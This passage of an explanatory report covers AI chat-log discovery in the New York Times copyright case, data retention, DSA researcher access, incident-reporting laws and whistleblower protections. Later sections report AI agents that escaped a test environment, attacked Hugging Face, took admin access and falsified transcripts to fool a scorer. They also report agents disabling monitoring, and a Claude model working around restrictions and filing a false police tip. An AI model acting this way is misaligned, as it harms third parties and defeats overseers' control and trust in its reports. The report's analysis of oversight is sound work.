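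Judge Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026, writing that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents" (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). His ruling relied on three safeguards: the reduced sample size, de-identification and the protective order (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). He found that the wiretap case was different because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also found no precedent requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery, the process in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over evidence.

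The reasoning on relevance has held up well. In its later defence, OpenAI itself divided the number of copied passages by 20 million, using the supposedly irrelevant chats to produce its best statistic. But that calculation requires only counting the chats, not reading them. The privacy reasoning is weaker. People type their messages voluntarily, but few expect opposing lawyers in a copyright case to read them, and a safeguard can be adequate even when a more protective one was available with little extra effort.

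One such option was to have a neutral expert run both sides' searches over all 20 million chats and release only the matches. That would have protected users without revealing the publishers' strategy to OpenAI. The publishers would have wanted to check what the searches missed, but a small sample wouldn't have been enough. If they had read 30,000 unmatched chats and found no missed cases, up to 2,000 could have remained in the 20 million. To miss fewer cases, the expert would have had to search broadly, for short runs of matching words, and accept many false matches.

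### Redactions, replacements and 88 million more chats

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Judge Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived on January 22, about a week before fact discovery closed. In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say this version still hid some of their names and web domains, making their articles harder to find.

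In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs predate OpenAI's filter to block regurgitation. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the judge left the privacy terms to a confidential settlement conference. That was an odd choice, because those users can't find out what protections they have.

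The publishers' main accusations in the sanctions motion are that OpenAI misled the court about its ability to search its logs and replaced chats they had selected as evidence. They say OpenAI claimed for two years that it couldn't readily search the logs, although it already had search tools and, by June 2023, 78 million de-identified conversations. They say it replaced about a tenth of the 20 million selected chats, partly because it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and partly because of a "processing error". The motion puts each cause at 5%, but the 731,402 chats it attributes to the error are less than 4% of the sample. The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat "substantial and systematic" regurgitation as proven.

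OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, as MLex reported in *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The motion was still pending in September, when both sides asked Judge Stein to decide central questions without a trial. PPC Land reports in *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* that the publishers are holding back their claims about ChatGPT's outputs until the court rules on sanctions. They were also still waiting for the judgment on November 2, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

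### 24 copied passages

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million chats. The publishers' experts reported similar or lower rates for their own clients. The last two columns below follow from those rates:

| Whose articles | Reported rate | Expected cases in 20 million chats | Random chats needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
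|---|---|---|---|
| All the publishers (OpenAI's expert) | 0.00012% | 24 | 2.5 million |
| The Times and Daily News papers | 0.00011% | 22 | 2.7 million |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 | 15 million |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 | 38 million |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 | 150 million |

A sample of 30,000 chats is large enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, but it would have had only about a 4% chance of containing even one of these copies. Estimating the overall rate didn't require 20 million chats, but the smaller publishers needed at least that many chats to have a reasonable chance of finding their own articles, and looking for copies of one particular article would take more. The Intercept's rate implies less than one case in 20 million chats, so its expert presumably searched a larger set.

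Even at the low rate of 24 in 20 million, every billion chats would contain about 1,200 copied passages, though the longest that OpenAI reports from the experts' searches was only 43 words.

The replaced chats weaken the sample but don't overturn its main result. For the true rate of copying to reach even 1 in 10,000, the missing tenth would have to contain copied passages more than 800 times as often as the chats OpenAI handed over, which seems very unlikely. The gap matters more to the publishers' separate claim that ChatGPT fetched their pages from the web to answer questions, because their expert concluded that such chats were under-represented. A court could therefore more easily justify barring OpenAI from presenting the sample as representative than declaring systematic regurgitation proven.

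### What companies keep and who can read it

A company can be forced to hand over only the data it has kept. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), the lecturer Ryan Kriger argues that a company that really cared about privacy would collect less data. Collecting less does reduce the risk to users, but deleting data early also destroys evidence that an injured user or an auditor may need.

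The main consumer services had these terms in late 2025:

| Service | How long the company keeps chats | When its staff or contractors may read them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties | To investigate abuse, give support or meet legal duties, and to improve models unless the user opts out |
| Claude | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion; up to two years if flagged for breaking the rules | To enforce the rules, or when the user sends feedback |
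| Gemini | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that reviewers have examined, even if the user deletes the original | To improve the service, after separating the chat from the account |

OpenAI's lawyers still described a 30-day period to the court in May 2026. Companies change these terms often and offer businesses different ones, so an auditor should get the version that applied when users wrote the chats. That version determines what is missing from the sample and shows what users had been told.

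### Totals that the company computes itself

Software can now summarise millions of chats so that people have to read few or none of them. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model then names each remaining group and checks the descriptions again for private information before analysts see the topics and counts.

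In a test on artificial conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It has also found misuse that was not visible in any single chat, including a network of accounts that wrote spam for search engines.

A minimum group size, like added noise, hides rare dangers along with private problems, so a lone user asking about a pathogen would never appear in the public totals. Anthropic deals with this by letting authorised safety staff trace suspicious groups back to accounts, but the privacy protection then depends on who is using the system. A minimum group size also lacks the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy.

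OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), used a similar approach on more than a million messages. Software removed personal details, and models classified the messages without the researchers reading them. When the study linked usage to people's jobs, it reported results only for groups of at least 100 users. The researchers tested the classifiers on 149 messages from a public dataset. The models agreed well with human readers on whether a message was about work but poorly on whether the user was satisfied, which the human readers also disagreed about.

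The study left out minors, deleted chats and people who had opted out of training. Excluding those who opted out respects their wishes, but people with something sensitive to discuss may be more likely to opt out, so the results could understate sensitive uses. OpenAI (2025) nevertheless cited the study in its December brief against producing the logs, so its opponents had to answer a study whose data they couldn't examine.

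Classification errors matter most for rare harms. If 100 chats in a million involve planning an attack, a classifier that catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag about 1,100 chats, eleven times the true number. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare. No outsider could have produced this valuable estimate, but a small error rate could change it a great deal.

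The company also chooses the categories, the thresholds and which results to publish. An outside auditor could check much of this by labelling a few thousand random chats in a restricted environment and comparing her labels with the software's. To check a rare harm, she would also need to label extra chats that the software had flagged, and weight them to correct for how they were selected. The public could then rely on totals from millions of conversations without the auditor having to read more than a few thousand.

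### Researcher access under the EU's Digital Services Act

American courts grant access to conversation logs only when somebody sues. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the law on online platforms and search engines, gives researchers a way to obtain data without a lawsuit. The article covers services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to public health, elections or fundamental rights, or the measures a service takes against them.

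A researcher applies to the national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, needs the data and can keep it safe. The regulator then sends the company a formal request. Under rules that took effect in October 2025, the regulator can require her to work in a secure environment.

The company has 15 days to ask for a change, and only on two grounds. Either it doesn't have the data, or access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request, such as different data or more restricted access. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. According to the law's preamble, commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs.

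Under this ranking rule, security and secrecy are more likely to change the form of access than to prevent it. The company can't raise users' privacy as a separate objection, but the researcher has to satisfy data protection law before the regulator approves her. The regulator, rather than the company that holds the logs, therefore considers privacy before anyone sees them. In the ChatGPT case, the judge had to consider privacy after the sides had spent months arguing about the sample.

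The procedure is too new to have much of a track record, but companies have resisted the simpler duty to let researchers collect public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including obstructing that access.

Article 40 is hard to apply to chatbots because the DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which a private conversation doesn't do. A chatbot that searches the web looks more like a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, and the Commission said it was assessing whether to designate the service. A designation limited to search could still leave out the conversations that concern safety researchers most, such as a teenager confiding in the chatbot without any web search.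 Article 40 applies more easily to Grok when it operates inside X, which the Commission designated in 2023.

Before applying, a researcher should therefore check the Commission's list of designated services and which features each entry covers. She should also request only the data her question requires. A request for weekly counts of chats about self-harm, with the classifier's error rates, gives the company much less to object to than a request for the chats themselves.

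## Reporting incidents and concerns to governments

A researcher can request records only if she knows there is something to look for. When an AI system causes harm, its developer is often the first to find out, and must choose whether to tell the public, report it confidentially to an authority, or keep quiet.

The right choice between public notice, a confidential report and silence depends on who can act on the information. Public notice reaches victims the developer can't identify and lets outsiders judge the company's response, but it also alerts attackers to any weakness that is still open. A confidential report lets officials warn other companies and notice patterns across developers, though the public can't tell whether they did either. Silence is reasonable for the few days a developer may need to establish what happened. It is hardest to justify keeping the news from the people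 affected, who may need to change their passwords long before the investigation ends. A developer can tell them immediately, the authority within days and everyone else once the weakness is fixed.

### California's confidential route

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- access to a model's weights without permission, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
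- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds require actual harm, so if a thief copied the weights of a leading model, this law would not require the developer to report it until someone was hurt. Only the fourth kind covers near misses.

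The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the office, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer can amend the report later, so an unfinished investigation doesn't justify missing the deadline. Both deadlines run from discovery, which gives a developer with poor monitoring more time to report than one that watches its models closely.

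Members of the public can report incidents too, although the office has to review only the reports from developers.

The reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, with no public-interest exception like the one in the EU's access law. The office or the attorney general may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. This requirement slows sharing but does not forbid it. Privacy is not among the listed risks, and the law's redaction clause also omits it.

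The exemption doesn't stop a developer from publishing the same facts itself. The reporting section also doesn't bar the attorney general from using a report against the company that sent it, so a cautious lawyer may advise the company to write as little as the form allows.

The public is supposed to get anonymised totals. From January 1, 2027, the office must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise the same four interests. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on that date, and no totals had appeared by early December 2026.

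When they do appear, they may be hard to interpret. So few companies train models of this size that readers could guess which companies were behind a total of one or two, which will tempt the office to keep the details vague. A total of zero could mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed or that nothing met the narrow definition. The office could help by also publishing how many reports it received and how many it decided did not qualify, neither of which would identify a company.

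### Shorter deadlines in New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports for the companies that have signed it.

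| Rule | Event | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
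| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The European reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. A separate article of the EU AI Act sets similar deadlines for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. Makers of these systems will report to national authorities once those rules apply.

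A short deadline helps warn people quickly but leaves little time to learn why an incident happened. After three days, a developer may know little more than that its model did something it shouldn't have. The EU code therefore requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, whereas California only allows an amended report. The code also requires developers to report serious security breaches even if nobody gets hurt, so it would cover thefts of model weights that California's definition misses.

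### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit known software flaws. Some of the agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most of the chronology comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an August letter from 29 members of Congress published by Representative Casar's office (2026), and a September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026).

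| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public knew afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 8–12 | Agents set up a shared message board, then attack Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion and suspects an autonomous agent | That it happened, but not whose agent it was |
| July 21 | OpenAI says that its own models were responsible | The culprit |
| July 29 – August 16 | Staff from METR and Redwood Research spend six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits | Nothing new from them yet |
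| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports | The scale: about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| By September 9 | Outside researchers find nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website | That agents had also been coordinating elsewhere |

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first warning and could alert its users without knowing who had attacked it. It is less clear when OpenAI first knew about the intrusion. The members of Congress inferred from both companies' statements that it began several days before OpenAI noticed, and they asked when OpenAI noticed and which government agencies it had told. Still, OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, well within California's 15-day reporting deadline.

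SB 53 probably didn't require a report. Nobody died or was injured, and no one has suggested damage near a billion dollars, which leaves only the deception category. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified commands, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer in a test of hacking, not of deception. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An outsider can't settle the question by asking the state for OpenAI's report, because of the records exemption.

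OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the scope and terms of the work, as Anthropic could in METR's later assessment there. METR said its report noted every redaction important to its conclusions. OpenAI limited the report to thirty quoted snippets of the agents' raw reasoning, and METR paraphrased others. METR's private version had more than a hundred. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model behind about 95% of the agents.

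Senator Blumenthal's office, citing The New York Times, complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and supplied data from a single week. METR's account partly supports this. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts METR read were from July 7 or later. But OpenAI also shared more data when METR asked, including a much larger set of transcripts for the third visit.

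The end date of METR's assignment seems to have hurt its investigation more than the start date. The assignment excluded the week of July 13 to 19, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. By the end of that week, they had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and METR's copy of the board dates from July 20. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board but couldn't rule it out, which weakened its evidence about the week it was allowed to study.

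METR also admitted to some restraint in its judgement calls about drafting and redactions, because it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, so readers can probably trust the findings more than the tone.

METR left out a few search terms because they named outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. The omission may have given those services time to check and repair their systems. METR gives intellectual property as the reason for the limit on quotations and the cuts about training, neither of which helped fix anything.

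### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and one of at least 80 cyber incidents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

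The state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that it created a public nuisance. It wants court orders to change the company's conduct, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each incident as one violation, 80 incidents would cost the defendants a total of $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting by user would produce a far larger sum, but orders to change its conduct may well matter more than the penalties.

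OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has found, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and said the company would keep working with the attorney general.

No court has tested these allegations, and the figures of 80 and 27 may rest on different definitions of an incident. If they are comparable, more than 50 incidents remained unpublished four months after the break-in. Some may involve other organisations' systems that still need repair, which would justify withholding names and methods. It wouldn't justify withholding the number of incidents, and doing so only delayed scrutiny. Publishing the number wouldn't have helped an attacker, and it would have shown that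 the Hugging Face incident was not isolated.

Boone mentions another item in the complaint that fits SB 53 better than the break-in does. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so deceptively and outside a test, the law's deception category could apply, depending on how much the behaviour increased the risk of catastrophe.

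METR proposed a partial remedy in July. According to The Decoder, companies would systematically log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. If the logs used shared definitions, readers could also tell whether 80 and 27 are counts of the same thing.

### The false police tip

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

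In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police nevertheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Detecting the tip late was a monitoring failure, but waiting to report it after that would have been a choice about disclosure. Neither delay was needed to protect a fix, because the police had no flaw to repair and Anthropic could carry out its main remedy, suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, whether or not the police knew. A false lead in a murder case can waste a detective's week or put an innocent person under suspicion, so Anthropic should have told the police about the tip on the day it found out, even if it knew nothing else.

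The public report could reasonably take longer, because Anthropic had to search its records for similar cases. It also went beyond what California's law would have required for the tip, which injured nobody. A developer deserves some credit for volunteering an embarrassing story, but publishing a thorough report in October doesn't make up for calling the people affected late.

### What whistleblower law protects

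All of these routes depend on the company deciding to use them. Employees may know about an incident the company has not reported, but their contracts usually forbid them to discuss confidential information.

SB 53 overrides such contracts for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. The developer can't enforce a policy or contract that prevents such reports, and can't retaliate against employees who make them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal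 reporting channel.

If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking.

US federal trade secret law gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. EU law goes further by protecting public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger.

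Suppose an employee on the safety team learns that the developer ran the toxin test five times and published only the most reassuring result. She may send the dates and scores to the attorney general even if her contract calls them confidential, because the published account may be a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. She should leave out the toxin answers, which the attorney general doesn't need to see the problem. If she sends the same scores to an evaluator whose agreement doesn't cover them, SB 53 doesn't clearly protect her.

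Even an unenforceable contract can keep people quiet if they believe it binds them. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement terms or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former staff from the terms. A confidentiality agreement should therefore name the authorities that employees can still contact, in words that someone without a lawyer can understand.

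### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A public dispute over the line between authorised and unauthorised disclosure began in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had accused three safety researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI was vaguer when it told CBS News that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

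OpenAI later said that each of the dismissed safety team members had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo the company gave to the press, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not disclose its specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

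The researchers reject this account, though they were not all given the same explanation:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any and calls the dismissals pretextual, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
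- Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company gave her access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it.

In a joint letter, they also denied leaking to The Information concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. They warned that the dismissals were frightening colleagues into silence and might become an excuse to limit outside evaluators. METR declined to comment to NPR.

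Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has a good reason not to publish accusations against named former employees, but it could still give them the details privately in writing, as Balesni has invited it to do. The fear about METR has so far proved only partly justified. OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR about six weeks after the dismissals, although Apollo Research soon complained that its own access was too narrow.

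SB 53 may not help the researchers much, even if their account is accurate. METR is neither an authority nor a manager, so talking to its staff is not a protected report. The law would cover safety concerns the researchers had raised with their superiors, if those concerns met the law's test and contributed to the dismissals. Employees who tell an evaluator too little weaken its investigation, but they may lose their jobs for sharing too much, possibly under a rule they never see.

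On October 31, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company. A more specific safeguard would be a written protocol, agreed before an evaluator arrives, that lists what staff may share, names someone who can quickly approve anything else, and requires a log of what they share. If OpenAI had such a log for METR's visits, a neutral reader could compare it with the accusations without publishing the confidential material.
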